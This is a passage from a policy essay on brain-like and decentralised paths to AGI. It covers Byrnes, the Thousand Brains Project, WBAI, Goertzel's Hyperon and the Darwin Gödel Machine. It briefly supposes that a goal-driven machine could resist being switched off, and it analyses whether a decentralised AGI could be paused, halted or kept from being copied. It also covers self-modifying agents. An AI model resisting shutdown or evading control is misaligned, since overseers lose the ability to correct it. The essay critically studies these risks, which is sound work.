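Byrnes expects that once the new method is known, tens of thousands of actors around the world will be able to train a superintelligence from scratch. He thinks governments would be only slightly safer if they knew where every large data centre was and what code it was running. He has even less hope for controls on the research itself, which he describes as people "playing with toy models" and publishing the results. He calls regulating that "a hell of an ask" and thinks it too unlikely to be worth discussing. He mentions that the US once tried to restrict the export of an algorithm, but the algorithm spread anyway and the courts struck down the restriction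 as unconstitutional.

Byrnes also worries about how researchers on alternative paths describe their work. Campaigns against AGI mostly target language models, so a researcher who wants to replace language models can sound like an ally. Byrnes says that almost everyone he can think of who is doing the most dangerous kind of research describes it in safety terms such as "controllability", "robustness" and "interpretability". He thinks they are sincere but mistaken. Byrnes has his own position to defend, since he has also disputed Jeff Hawkins's views on the risks of brain-like AI. But his warning applies to GCRI's coding, in which a project could count as active on safety because of a few sentences on its website.

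If brain-like AI could go from "irrelevant" to superintelligent in two years or less, safety work has to come before the approach looks important. Byrnes wants researchers to use the period when brain-like AI is still good only for toy demonstrations to develop alignment methods (ways of giving an AI the intended goals) and protocols for testing systems in isolation. He doubts that people could leave this work to the new AI, because by the time it was good enough to help, it could invent superintelligence more easily than it could make superintelligence safe. Testing for dangerous capabilities, the basis of frontier safety frameworks, would also be less reliable, because a system that keeps learning might fail a test and work out the answer the following week.

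But if Greenblatt is right about crude versions, or if a new paradigm looks as modest in small experiments as the innovations that Gundlach and colleagues studied, a small group with a promising method would need a large cluster to make it work, or at least to find out that it works. The group would have to raise money and rent thousands of chips. Investors and cloud companies could then influence its work, and compute thresholds could apply to it. Forethought similarly concludes that if most important innovations depend on scale, capping the size of training runs does more good than earlier estimates suggested, and there is less need to restrict research.

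What a group publishes matters whether or not its method needs large amounts of computing power. In Byrnes's scenario, where it doesn't, the only way to slow down deliberately is for one group to be well ahead, keep its algorithm secret and use its lead for careful testing. He thinks this might allow a delay of months. If the method does need scale, a small group that publishes early gives the idea to whoever owns the largest computing cluster, and the group's own views on safety then have little influence.

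## Two open brain-inspired projects: the Thousand Brains Project and the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative

The Thousand Brains Project, a small US nonprofit, publishes its code, its documentation and recordings of its research meetings, where researchers discuss ideas well beyond what the software implements. The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative (WBAI), a nonprofit in Tokyo, publishes designs that would let programmers who know little neuroscience build the parts of a brain-like AI. Both hope to reach general AI by copying the brain, and leaders of both have discussed the dangers in public. But they want to copy different parts of the brain and give almost opposite reasons for thinking the result would be safe.

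### Monty, a system that learns by moving

Jeff Hawkins co-founded the handheld-computer companies Palm and Handspring before he started Numenta in 2005, according to The Jim Rutt Show's *Jeff Hawkins and Viviane Clay on the Thousand Brains Theory*. Numenta studied the neocortex and began work on the present system in 2021. In November 2024 it released the code and announced that the Gates Foundation was paying part of the cost, but didn't give the amount. In January 2025 Numenta turned the project into an independent nonprofit under Viviane Clay, who already directed it. Numenta listed seven full-time employees besides Clay. Hawkins joined the nonprofit's board and advises on research, and he kept his seat on Numenta's board. The job site Tech Jobs for Good lists the nonprofit's staff as 10 to 24, all working remotely.

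The project's software, Monty, is named after Vernon Mountcastle, a neuroscientist who proposed that every patch of the neocortex runs the same basic circuit. Hawkins theorizes that each of these patches, or columns, learns its own models of whole objects. The brain would then hold thousands of models of a coffee cup, and its columns would vote on what they are sensing. Monty copies that arrangement. The Thousand Brains Project's *The Legend of Monty* (2025) lists the software's main parts as sensor modules, learning modules and a shared messaging protocol.

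A sensor module senses a small patch of the world, such as the part of a mug under a fingertip, and outputs the features there with their position and orientation. A learning module, the counterpart of a cortical column, stores each learned object as a set of features at positions relative to one another. When the sensor module detects an object, the learning module keeps a list of hypotheses about which object it is, how it is oriented and where the sensor is on it.

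After the sensor moves, the module raises or lowers each hypothesis's score according to how well it matches what the sensor finds at the new spot. A curved surface could belong to a mug, a bowl or a ball, but if there is a handle a few centimetres away, only the mug keeps a high score. Learning modules with different sensors compare their hypotheses. Monty can also pick its next movement to test the place where the two leading hypotheses differ most.

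If no stored object fits, the module adds a new one. Like Soar, Monty therefore has no single large training run to compare with a compute threshold. The Thousand Brains Project's *2026 and Beyond* (2025) includes continuous learning, low power use and small amounts of training data among the design principles.

Monty is still a long way from AGI. Much of the recent work is on recognising objects made of other objects, such as a mug with a logo on it. The team has also tried the system on robots and with ultrasound. According to the Thousand Brains Project's *Q2 Roadmap and Q1 Review* (2026), the team hired another software engineer in the first quarter of 2026, merged 197 code changes and got a prototype working with MuJoCo, a physics simulator that robotics researchers use.

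### Clay's case for openness

The project releases its code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell it provided they keep the copyright notice. Numenta has also put all its patents related to the project under a non-assert pledge, a public promise not to enforce them against people who use the approach.

In January 2026, ash, a member of the Thousand Brains Project's forum, questioned the project's long-term goals. Clay answered at length in the project's *On the risks and benefits of open-sourcing*, adding that the team had also discussed the matter internally. Few groups of this size have defended a publication policy in such detail.

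Clay thinks it is unrealistic to expect a powerful technology to stay under the control of one well-meaning owner. She believes people who want to do harm will find a way to get it, so she calls keeping it from them a "hopeless battle" and would rather let everyone use and understand it. Her premise is believable for a remote team of about a dozen, which would struggle to keep secrets from a determined government. But her argument is stronger against permanent secrecy than against delay. A project that publishes its ideas as it goes gives up the months of careful testing that Byrnes hopes secrecy might allow.

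Clay also expects open code to help people find faults and build defences. The project releases everything needed to repeat its results, including the training data, whereas many "open" language models are released only as weights. Running Monty doesn't require a large budget, so a university lab or a hobbyist can check it. Clay hopes that more safety researchers will contribute as the system improves, and that publishing the research meetings early will give policymakers more time to prepare.

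However, the low cost also helps attackers. The price of hardware still limits who can train a stronger version of an open language model, but that limit would disappear if Byrnes is anywhere near right that brain-like AGI could train on a gaming GPU. Faults are also easier to find than to remove from every copy, because the project can correct its own repository but the MIT licence doesn't require anyone to install the correction.

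Clay's point about transparency is easier to check. A developer can look at Monty's hypotheses and their scores and see why it identified an object as a mug. Nobody can do this as directly with a large language model. Clay claims this only for Monty "in its current iteration". In a much larger system, each stored model might stay readable, but thousands of modules that had learned about people and institutions could still interact in ways that nobody could follow.

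The patents are meant to stop any one company from capturing the technology. Clay says the project will keep patenting new findings and put those patents under the same pledge, so that it can defend its users against legal attacks. A large company could still take the code, improve it in private and give nothing back, because the MIT licence allows this.

The pledge also has a drawback for safety. A patent holder can refuse a licence to a weapons manufacturer, for example, but gives up that power by promising not to enforce the patent. The announcements of the pledge list no exceptions. IIIM, the Icelandic institute with the civilian research policy, at least chooses its partners, but the Thousand Brains Project cannot control who uses Monty or for what purpose.

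### Who benefits from open technology

Ash replied that the same reasoning had failed several times in the past decade or so. The best-resourced users had been the main adopters of face recognition and open language models, for example. Voice and video deepfakes had created new kinds of crime, and people had lost their careers to image generators. Ash expected Monty to be worse because its natural use is in robots. Making them takes a production line and a supply chain, which nobody can rent the way anyone can rent an expensive server for a few hundred dollars an hour.

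Clay conceded the point about hardware and agreed that open code doesn't solve everything, but she argued that progress would happen anyway. The brain is a blueprint that anyone can study, she said, "so someone will do it", and her project tries to do it as safely and transparently as possible. She added that Monty was nowhere near replacing anyone's job, which leaves time to adapt, and asked for suggestions.

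Members of the older Numenta forum had reached a similar impasse years before. In *Open source AGI*, a discussion from about 2019, one member asked whether the company should keep its ideas secret if it found the way to AGI. Some thought it was far too early to worry, and one of them had calculated that simulating a brain with Numenta's methods would take a supercomputer with specially designed chips. Another member thought chipmakers could already build suitable hardware and only a working theory was missing. That member considered open source safer than the alternatives but still expected that "big money will rule us all" once someone had the theory.

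The objection is a good argument against the hope that openness alone spreads the benefits. It is a weaker argument for secrecy, since a secret Monty would have belonged only to Numenta, and ash didn't ask the project to change course. Ash's examples also leave out open software, such as Linux, that has been useful to nearly everyone. Still, Clay's reply is incomplete, because building brain-like AI sooner could do harm even if someone would eventually build it anyway. The time she counts on is also useful only if somebody notices when it is running out.

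One forum member proposed a working group to steer the technology as it matured, drawing on experience with a popular video game mod. More than a hundred communities had run their own versions of the mod, some in ways that hurt players. The member had no power over these communities but included corrections in updates they wanted anyway, and most accepted the corrections. Ash called the comparison "deeply unserious" given the stakes, and expected companies to ignore any such steering once they had working instructions. Steering would probably have the most effect while the original team still makes the best version, and the least on a well-funded company that has overtaken that team.

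### How the project would notice a change in risk

Ash and Clay agreed that Monty needs no special precautions yet, though ash predicted that it would need them later. Clay names no capability, date or event that would lead the project to reconsider its openness, and none appears in the published outlines of its quarterly reviews. The Thousand Brains Project's *2025 Q3 Review* (2025) covers composite objects, ease of use, outside interest and modelling how objects behave. The early 2026 review covers hiring, video production, software and theory. These outlines are only chapter headings for videos, so a speaker may have mentioned risk without a heading for it.

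The quarterly reviews would be a convenient place for a safety check, because the team already uses them to measure progress against a roadmap. The team would need to write down in advance which results would be worrying. One candidate is Monty going from recognising objects to planning long sequences of actions to reach a goal. Another is steep improvement from simply adding more learning modules or computing power, since a large company could then overtake the project quickly. Somebody would also need the authority to hold back a recording or code while others examined it.

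The hardest part is timing, because the project publishes its research meetings before it writes the code. A check on what Monty can do would therefore come after the important idea was already public. The team would have to judge the idea before there was anything to test. If it judged wrongly, it could stop publishing new work, but it couldn't withdraw the copies people already had.

### Hawkins and Byrnes on drives

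The project may lack urgency partly because Hawkins doesn't expect brain-like AI to threaten humanity's survival. Fitzgerald and colleagues coded Numenta's earlier project as dismissive of safety based on his 2015 statement, "I don't see machine intelligence posing any threat to humanity." That code wouldn't fit the present nonprofit well, because Clay accepts that the technology could be misused and could greatly change society. Under the survey's rules, her view would probably make the project at least "moderate."

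Hawkins devotes a chapter of *A Thousand Brains* to the existential risks of machine intelligence. *Nothing to worry about in AGI*, a blog post about his conversation with the podcaster Sam Harris, summarises his argument. The neocortex builds models of the world, while hunger, fear of death and sexual desire come from older parts of the brain. In his view, engineers want only the modelling, so they will build only the neocortex, and the machine will have no urge to survive or to dominate anyone. Hawkins accepts that machine intelligence carries risk but does not consider the risk existential.

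In *Book review*, Byrnes gives Hawkins "full credit" for first interesting him in the idea that neuroscience might lead to AGI. He also agrees with Hawkins that designers needn't copy human drives, but he objects that they have to put something in their place. In *New version of Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety*, Byrnes writes that a brain-like AGI will have a "reward function slot" in its source code. A reward function is the part of the program that scores how well things are going, and the system learns to do whatever raises the score. Designers can put anything they like in the slot. If they choose the wrong reward function, he expects an AGI that doesn't care whether people live or die, and he says nobody yet knows what the right one is.

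A system that has a model of the world still needs goals. Monty's designers already face a small version of this problem, because they have to choose what its sensor movements are for. For now, Monty moves its sensor mostly to identify the object it is sensing, and little could go wrong with that goal. A robot that runs a warehouse or does scientific research would need much broader goals.

The two men disagree about whether a machine needs a dangerous drive to behave dangerously. Hawkins treats self-preservation as an instinct that engineers can omit. But even without fear, a machine with a goal and a good model of the world could work out that it won't reach the goal if someone switches it off. Much of what makes people care about each other, such as sympathy and guilt, also seems to depend on the old brain, so a machine with only a neocortex would lack those feelings along with fear and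 appetite.

Hawkins's argument works against the idea that a machine would spontaneously develop an animal's will to live, but not against Byrnes's concern that a machine could competently pursue a badly chosen goal. Byrnes can't show that designers will choose badly, and early systems with narrow aims may be easy to correct. But if he is right, the reward function needs at least as much research as the cortex does, and a project that copies only the cortex leaves that research to whoever uses its code.

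### The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative

WBAI proposes to copy the whole brain, including its older parts. In *The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative*, Arakawa and Yamakawa describe it as a nonprofit, established in August 2015, that runs seminars and hackathons and develops software platforms for other researchers. Its chair is Hiroshi Yamakawa, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo who ran the AI laboratory of the Japanese internet company Dwango until 2019. In 2020, Fitzgerald and colleagues classed WBAI as a small-medium project and listed Panasonic, Toshiba and Toyota among its supporters.

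Yamakawa (2021) explains in *The whole brain architecture approach* that there are far too many ways to combine AI components into a mind, and that copying the brain narrows the choice. But very few people know enough about both neuroscience and software to do it, so WBAI splits the job. People who know the brain write a "brain reference architecture", and programmers build software from it.

A reference architecture has two layers. The first maps the brain's circuits and the connections between them. Its smallest unit is a group of neurons of the same type in the same region, because whole regions are too coarse to guide a programmer and modeling the chemistry inside each neuron would make the software needlessly complicated. The second layer is a diagram of what each circuit might compute.

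Yamakawa's example is the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help select actions. The map shows one group of neurons there sending a dopamine signal to others. The diagram represents this circuit as a standard form of reinforcement learning, in which one component estimates the value of each possible action and the dopamine signal carries the difference between expected and received reward. A programmer can build both components without any knowledge of dopamine.

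Nobody knows what most of the brain's circuits compute. WBAI fills the gaps by breaking a mental function into parts that fit the known anatomy, and it treats the result as a hypothesis. It accepts rival diagrams of the same circuit. When separate teams have built software for different tasks, WBAI plans to merge the components that correspond to the same circuit, hoping the combined system can transfer what it learns between tasks.

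Yamakawa lists four milestones: a map of nearly the whole brain, a diagram of what it computes, software that covers those computations, and then a search for AGI among variations of that software. He acknowledges that something may still be missing after the search. WBAI's published target for human-level AGI was around 2030, which Yamakawa described in 2017 as the average estimate of people involved in the project.

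### Why WBAI thinks a human-like machine is safer

Yamakawa takes the danger more seriously than Hawkins does. In a 2017 Future of Life Institute interview, *Understanding Artificial General Intelligence*, he compared a large field where everyone carries a bamboo spear with a small room full of bombs. Ten people in the room might watch and trust one another, but ten billion could not. He thinks there will inevitably be periods when the power to destroy humanity exceeds the power to defend it. He also expects AGI to take over AI research quickly, with great numbers of artificial researchers working around the clock. Asked whether it was too early for safety research, he said it was not "at all too early".

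His main safety argument is that an AI modelled on the human brain would more easily share human behaviour and values, and that people could communicate with it more easily, even if it became much more intelligent than they are. Fitzgerald and colleagues quote WBAI's website as calling it a relatively safe choice to build the first AGI "in a form similar to ...", which was part of their reason for classifying the group as active on safety.

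Unlike Hawkins's plan, WBAI's includes the parts of the brain that Byrnes considers essential. Its diagrams cover the basal ganglia and the amygdala, which is involved in fear and other emotions. But a rough copy of the brain might not have human values. Yamakawa describes four ways to test how faithful the software is: comparing its structure with the anatomical map, its components' behaviour with the diagram, its activity with recordings from real brains, and its overall performance with what the task requires. None of these tests directly measures whether the system cares about anyone. He also suggests that knowledge of human cognitive impairments could help explain problem behaviour in brain-inspired AI, though this interesting idea is not yet a test.

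A perfect copy would raise other worries. People with normal brains start wars and seize power, and a software copy might also be able to make thousands of copies of itself. Yamakawa's values also differ from those of many people who worry about AI. He said in the interview, as a "very personal view", that the survival of intelligence might one day matter more than the survival of the human race. Someone who holds that view might accept outcomes that others would call a catastrophe.

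WBAI's policy is to develop its architecture openly and make human-friendly AGI a public good. In a statement reproduced on Hatena, a Japanese bookmarking site, WBAI says its ideals were strongly influenced by the Asilomar AI Principles, a 2017 set of guidelines on research, ethics and long-term risk. WBAI also helped to translate the principles into Japanese. Its mission statement makes no exception for results that turn out to be dangerous. Such an exception would be awkward, because the designs are useful only if other people can read them, and a reference architecture explains an algorithmic insight to people who couldn't have worked it out themselves.

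WBAI is still active. Yamakawa also directs the AI Alignment Network, according to his profile (*Hiroshi Yamakawa*). *Invitation to Submit* (Yamakawa, Taniguchi and Nakashima, 2025) called for papers on interpretability, ethical alignment and safety for a session on safe brain-inspired AI at the ICONIP conference in Okinawa in November 2025. The conference timetable (ICONIP 2025, 2025) includes the session. *WBAI Incentive Award 2026* (Yamakawa, 2026) invited nominations for a 50,000 yen prize for work on brain-inspired AGI and announced an eleventh symposium for the summer or autumn. A recent winner works on brain simulations of individual patients, so WBAI's influence reaches well beyond its own staff.

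WBAI has done more than the Thousand Brains Project to bring safety researchers together, while Clay has defended publishing more fully. Clay's defence depends partly on people being able to build protections as fast as others find harmful uses. Yamakawa expects that they sometimes won't, and his picture of the crowded room seems to count against giving everyone the plans. In the published interview, he doesn't relate that worry to WBAI's open development, but he does say he would like several methods for calculating the existential risk from AGI. Either group could use such a method to decide when to stop publishing, but all four of WBAI's milestones are about building the system.

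## Hyperon and SingularityNET: a decentralised cognitive architecture

The Thousand Brains Project and WBAI both give their work away and can't control what others do with it. Ben Goertzel, who has worked on AGI for decades, hopes to address that problem through the system's design. His cognitive architecture, Hyperon, would run on many computers around the world with no single owner. He argues that an AGI built this way is less likely to cause a catastrophe than one inside a company's data centre. He made the case in two long blog posts in 2026, which give an unusually detailed risk assessment for a project pursuing an alternative path to AGI.

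### One knowledge store and several kinds of AI

*OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) argues that human-level intelligence has many interdependent parts, and that no simple design, including anything centred on a language model, will reach it. Hyperon is therefore designed to let several kinds of AI work on one shared store of knowledge, the Atomspace, which is a large network of small entries with labels and weights. An entry might record that a gene is active in a certain tissue and how confident the system is of this. The Atomspace can also hold programs written in MeTTa, the project's own language, so the system can examine and change its procedures much as it changes its facts.

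Neural networks handle language and perception. Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) draw conclusions from uncertain premises. MOSES evolves small programs, and an attention mechanism, ECAN, allocates processing time among entries. Suppose a biologist asks which genes affect how long flies live. A neural network could extract claims from published papers and store them, while MOSES evolved programs that predict lifespan from genetic data. PLN could then combine the best program with the published claims to reach a conclusion with a degree of confidence.

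Hyperon's developers want agents that can change their own architecture, whereas a Soar agent adds rules to a fixed one. Goertzel says in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* that his team's OmegaClaw agents already revise their own code and architecture after reflection and conversations with people.

### What exists so far

Goertzel relies on blockchains to run Hyperon without an owner. A blockchain is a record that many computers copy and update under shared rules, so that none can alter it alone. SingularityNET, the organisation he founded and runs, already operates a marketplace for AI services on existing blockchains. Developers list services in a public registry, and customers pay with a digital token, AGIX. Mafrur (2025) points out in *AI-Based Crypto Tokens* that the AI models themselves run off the blockchain. After reviewing the leading projects of this type, Mafrur concluded that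 many copy the structure of a centralised service and add payments and voting.

ASI Chain is the more ambitious successor, named after the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance, which SingularityNET formed with two other crypto projects in 2024. The chain's contracts will be written in MeTTa, the language Hyperon uses for reasoning. SingularityNET and its partners released a version for developers in November 2025 (Mitchell, 2025, *SingularityNET launches open-source AI platforms to decentralise development*). In April 2026, BlockEden.xyz's *ASI Alliance's ASI:Chain DevNet* gave the schedule as a public test network during 2026 and a main network in late 2026 or early 2027.

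Hyperon itself is further along. The ASI Alliance reported very fast versions of the Atomspace and MeTTa in its release announcement, though Goertzel added that the framework still needed work. He also says the biology company Rejuve.Bio uses PLN to read its data. But no outside group seems to have published a test of Hyperon's general abilities. Neither of Goertzel's essays gives a benchmark result, although he expects his team to beat the big companies' language models in some practical respects soon. His risk assessment therefore covers a design that has mostly not been run at the scale he has in mind.

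### The seven conditions

Goertzel wrote the first essay in reply to Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic wanted the world to keep the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI, and OpenAI wanted the United States to stay ahead while building up its defences. He thinks each company mistook one part of the solution for all of it.

He also sets a lower standard for AGI than most safety researchers. He says an AGI doesn't have to share human values in general, so long as it never destroys, enslaves or torments humanity. He calls this "acatastrophe". He thinks seven conditions, which he calls hinges, determine whether open or closed development is more likely to achieve it.

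| Condition | The question | Why Goertzel thinks it favours Hyperon on ASI Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint | Does AGI need a giant data centre that governments can find and limit? | Hyperon can use scattered, ordinary machines |
| Observability | Can people see what a near-AGI is doing, and whether it has rewritten or copied itself? | People can read its logical steps, stored knowledge and evolved programs |
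| Takeoff | Does self-improvement speed up gradually or suddenly? | He doesn't know, but small readable changes are easier to follow at any speed |
| Forkability | Can someone run a private copy for their own purposes? | A copy of the code lacks the live network's shared knowledge, reputation records and cooperating agents |
| Lead-scaling | Does the whole network stay ahead of a breakaway copy? | Every new participant makes the network better, so the copy falls behind |
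| Offence and defence | Does an early advantage in AI help attackers or defenders more? | Thousands of participants can look for attacks and share repairs |
| Stewardship | Do the people in charge want what is good for humanity, and are they competent? | The network serves a mixture of its participants, not shareholders or one state |

The list is useful even to someone who expects nothing from Hyperon, because it breaks "is open AI safer?" into narrower questions that people can investigate. Clay's defence of openness at the Thousand Brains Project includes no such list. But Goertzel attaches no probabilities to his answers and doesn't say what evidence would change them. All seven answers also favour the system he has spent years building, which is a reason to check them against each other.

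### Whether a pause could reach the network

Anthropic's proposed pause would require several well-funded labs in different countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. Goertzel replies that this is conceivable only if dangerous AI comes from training runs large enough to detect. A decentralised Hyperon would have no huge installation to inspect and no clear threshold to cross, so in his view the pause "was never enforceable here in the first place".

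His technical reason concerns how neural networks learn. Language models are trained with backpropagation, in which an error signal travels back through the whole network after each batch of examples. The chips have to exchange a lot of data quickly, which is easiest when they are in one building. Goertzel prefers methods such as predictive coding, in which each part of the network learns mostly from its own nearby prediction errors, so slow connections between distant machines would do less harm. He gives no figures for how well this works in a large system.

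He is right that a regulator who only watches big data centres could miss such a network. Byrnes agrees that this kind of monitoring is limited, but considers that a cause for alarm. The wider claim that nobody could pause decentralised AGI is much harder to support.

A pause can apply to people as well as to machines. SingularityNET has a chief executive, a foundation and a payroll, so a government could order its staff to stop work. Volunteers abroad might keep developing the public code, but a system that still depends on its developers would progress more slowly without the staff. If Greenblatt is right that crude versions come first and need large clusters, a rule about clusters would also apply to Hyperon when a pause would be most useful.

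Two of the seven conditions are also in tension. Goertzel says under "chokepoint" that the system doesn't need enormous computing power in one place, but under "lead-scaling" that the biggest network wins. If size helps that much, a company with a giant data centre could take the open code and run something larger than the volunteers' network. That wouldn't follow if the network's advantage came from its participants' knowledge rather than their hardware, but nobody has measured which it comes from.

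The most serious problem is that Goertzel treats the absence of a chokepoint as a fact everyone must adapt to, while his own project is trying to remove the chokepoint. He writes of "the world this architecture brings about". If AGI would otherwise need large data centres for another ten years, a group that removes that need also removes ten years in which governments could have slowed its development.

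### Making the network hard to copy

Goertzel concedes three weaknesses, two of which concern people who break away from the network. The first is that a defector may need only one dangerous capability. He imagines a group whose AGI is a tenth as intelligent as the global network. The group uses it to design a pathogen, then waits in a bunker while most of humanity dies. Defenders have to be good enough in every field to stop attackers who need only a brief advantage in one, and no network can recall a virus after its release. The second weakness is that a determined state could rebuild enough of the network's advantage for itself.

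In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*, Goertzel proposes a technical remedy called "cryptographic laterality", which would protect the part of Hyperon that chooses the next step of reasoning. At any point a logic engine could take a vast number of valid steps, nearly all of them useless, and he considers choosing well among them the hardest problem in logic-based AI. Hyperon would learn to choose by reasoning slowly at first, recording patterns in which steps proved useful, and reusing those patterns. He expects the patterns that hold across many fields to be the most valuable, and therefore the most worth stealing.

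So he wants to keep them in pieces, using secret sharing. In a simple version, three machines store the number 7 as the digits 3, 9 and 5, which add up to 17, and the last digit of the total is the secret. The digits on any two machines reveal nothing about it. If the machines hold a second secret in the same way, each can add its own two digits, and the three results then give the sum of the secrets without exposing either one to any machine. Secure multiparty computation extends this idea to more complicated calculations. In Goertzel's scheme, a group of machines would jointly work out the next reasoning step and reveal only that step. Encryption is slow, so ordinary reasoning would stay outside the protected layer.

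His goal, in slightly simplified notation, is

Fork(W) < θ < Cap(W)

where W is the live network and Cap(W) is its ability at a set of dangerous tasks. Fork(W) is the most that an attacker could achieve at those tasks with everything it managed to steal or rebuild, given a certain budget and amount of time. θ is the level at which a detached system could contribute to a catastrophe. Nobody has estimated any of the three. The inequality also puts the live network above the danger line on purpose. Even if the scheme worked perfectly, it would prevent theft and leave a system capable of catastrophe with whoever governs the network.

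Goertzel acknowledges other limits. He considers the main remaining threat to be an attacker who watches the network's outputs for a long time and trains an imitation. Someone could also create fake participants to form a majority. Carelessly logging the hidden patterns even once could ruin the whole scheme, and a young network wouldn't yet have learned enough patterns to be well protected. He also says the mathematics is at an early stage.

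Another problem is that Goertzel's scheme depends on many machines being much harder to corrupt than one, which stops being true when they all run the same faulty software. Chainflip, an unrelated crypto network that split the keys to its funds among many operators, lost about $12.6 million on 21 November 2026. According to Onchain Diary's *Chainflip*, the attacker registered as an operator with the minimum deposit and never joined the active group. Chainflip says that a flaw in a networking library still let the attacker run code on other operators' machines and extract their shares of the keys.

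### Whether the reasoning stays readable

Hyperon's clearest advantage over language models is on the observability condition, at least at a small scale. Someone who doubts one of PLN's conclusions can look up the premises, the rule that connected them and the confidence at each step. With a language model, researchers have to infer much of this from behaviour.

A larger system would be harder to follow. A single conclusion might rest on millions of steps, and some of its premises would come from neural networks that are no more transparent than any others. The first Riemann proof was readable in the same sense, and mathematicians relied on a computer to check it. A computer could also check whether each of PLN's steps follows the rules, but that wouldn't show whether the final plan would hurt anyone. PLN also doesn't require the Atomspace to be consistent, so an inspector might find a reassuring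 belief in one place and its opposite in another, and would need to know which one the system would use.

Part 2 makes the problem worse. Part 1 promises reasoning that anyone can inspect, but Part 2's scheme against copying hides the patterns that guide the reasoning, and no machine ever holds them in readable form. An inspector could still see the steps the system took, but not why it chose them over others. Goertzel plans an audit layer that could prove selected facts about a decision without revealing the rest. This might show that the network followed its procedures, but people would probably need to see the hidden patterns to find out whether it had learned something dangerous.

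### Who would be in charge

The third weakness Goertzel concedes is that somebody could capture the network's governance. If votes depend on token holdings, the rich can outvote everyone else. He wants to give weight to reputation as well and set constitutional limits on what participants can decide, but he calls this an unsolved engineering problem. The project doesn't seem to have published a constitution for ASI Chain.

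He described some planned safeguards in DefiLlama's *SingularityNET CEO on the ASI Alliance and the future of decentralised AGI*. Developers would check what code will do before deploying it, time locks would delay changes so that people could object, and token holders would elect delegates to run the chain. Checking code in advance works well for a fixed program with a precise requirement, such as never letting a payment exceed a balance. It helps much less with a system that keeps learning, or with a requirement like not harming people, which nobody knows how to write as a formula.

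Governance is currently fairly centralised. SingularityNET combines votes by AGIX holders with oversight from its foundation, according to Mafrur. When the alliance launched, Goertzel became chief executive, Fetch.ai's Humayun Sheikh became chairman, and two leaders of Ocean Protocol filled the remaining seats on the governing council, according to Yellow's *What caused the Fetch.ai Ocean Protocol dispute*. Ocean later left, complaining of pressure over its treasury and of slow governance that favoured appearances over products. Fetch.ai and SingularityNET dispute that account, Forkast reports. The partners' failure to agree about a treasury is a concern because they would one day have to agree on whether an AGI is safe.

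In September 2026 an attacker stole about $2.25 million from SingularityNET, Fetch.ai and NuNet. Rekt (2026) reports that the attacker got into SingularityNET's cloud infrastructure and used valid signatures to create new tokens. Toon (2026) puts the number of new tokens at 900 million AGIX. The attacker also emptied wallets that the analysis firm Bitquery had linked to staff. Bitquery warned afterwards that most of the signing keys had not changed.

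These reports don't mention any harm to Hyperon, and stealing tokens is different from stealing an AI. But the theft is relevant to the idea of a system without a single owner, because one organisation's cloud account gave an intruder the power to issue the network's currency. AGIX tokens also carry votes, so anyone who can forge them may be able to forge a majority, although neither report says this attacker tried.

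### Who could stop it

Other blockchains have been easier to interrupt than "decentralised" suggests. After a theft in September 2026, Cronos reversed 10,961 blocks of its history and recovered $111.2 million, according to Rekt. BlockSec describes how Arbitrum forced a change to its records to recover stolen funds after an attack in April. In both cases, people with enough influence over the network agreed that something had gone wrong and intervened.

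An AGI would be harder to contain. Reversing a ledger restores its balances, but doesn't retrieve an email or a pathogen design that the system has already sent elsewhere. Cronos failed to recover another $9.19 million that had left the chain. Most of Hyperon's reasoning would also run outside the blockchain, so the machines doing it could continue after the chain had stopped. The participants would also have to agree that the system was dangerous, which could take longer than noticing that money was missing.

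Goertzel's scheme against copying might help stop the system, since the hidden patterns work only when enough machines cooperate. If any 60 of 100 machines can compute the next step, 41 that refuse can halt the protected layer. Requiring more machines to cooperate would make the patterns harder to steal and the layer easier to halt, but it would also let a hostile minority shut the network down. Even with the protected layer halted, each machine could still do its own unprotected reasoning. The plan allows the network to refuse individual tasks, but Goertzel doesn't describe a procedure for halting the whole system.

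### Danger tests and a stopping rule

The closest thing to a stopping rule is a tiered approval system in Part 2. Low-risk tasks would need no special permission, moderately risky ones would go to a small committee of machines, and tasks relevant to a catastrophe would need a broad quorum and human review. Goertzel doesn't say which tasks belong in the top tier or who would review them. The system controls what users may ask of the finished network but doesn't limit how capable the developers make it.

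Neither the Hyperon team nor SingularityNET seems to have published a test for dangerous capabilities or said what result would lead them to stop. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) thought it unlikely that any method could ensure that an advanced AGI would be friendly to humans, and looked for a middle course between holding development back and rushing ahead. Tests would suit that outlook quite well, because they can show when a system has become more dangerous without guaranteeing that it is safe.

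The team also doesn't need to wait for ASI Chain. If the OmegaClaw agents can already rewrite their own code and architecture, the team could run the same tests before and after each revision and decide in advance which changes would lead it to switch an agent off.

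## The Darwin Gödel Machine: evolutionary search over self-modifying code

Goertzel says that his OmegaClaw agents revise their own code, but his essays include no test results for the revisions. There is much more evidence about a similar system built by researchers at the University of British Columbia and Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, a program that rewrites itself, tests the result and keeps a family tree of the working versions.

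The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that would change its own code only after proving mathematically that the change would help. Nobody can prove that for a realistic AI system, so Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with a test. They also followed evolution in keeping many variants at once.

### How the loop works

Each variant is a coding agent, which consists of a language model and an ordinary program that gives the model its instructions and tools. Only the program evolves. The first agent used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing files or overwriting them whole. The loop then repeats five steps:

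1. The software picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few working children.
2. OpenAI's o1 model reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement, worded like a request to a software engineer.
3. The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 programming tasks, and then 50 more if it can still edit code. On the harder of two benchmarks, the best children go on to another 140.
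5. The software stores the child if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

About half the children on the harder benchmark passed that last check. The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(score − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + number of working children)

An agent that solves half its tasks and has no children gets a selection weight of 0.5, while a childless agent that solves 20% gets about 0.05, so the stronger agent is about ten times as likely to become a parent. Once the stronger agent has four working children, its weight falls to 0.1 and it is only about twice as likely to be chosen. Weak agents keep a small chance of selection, which proved useful because the best agent's ancestors included two that had scored below their own parents.

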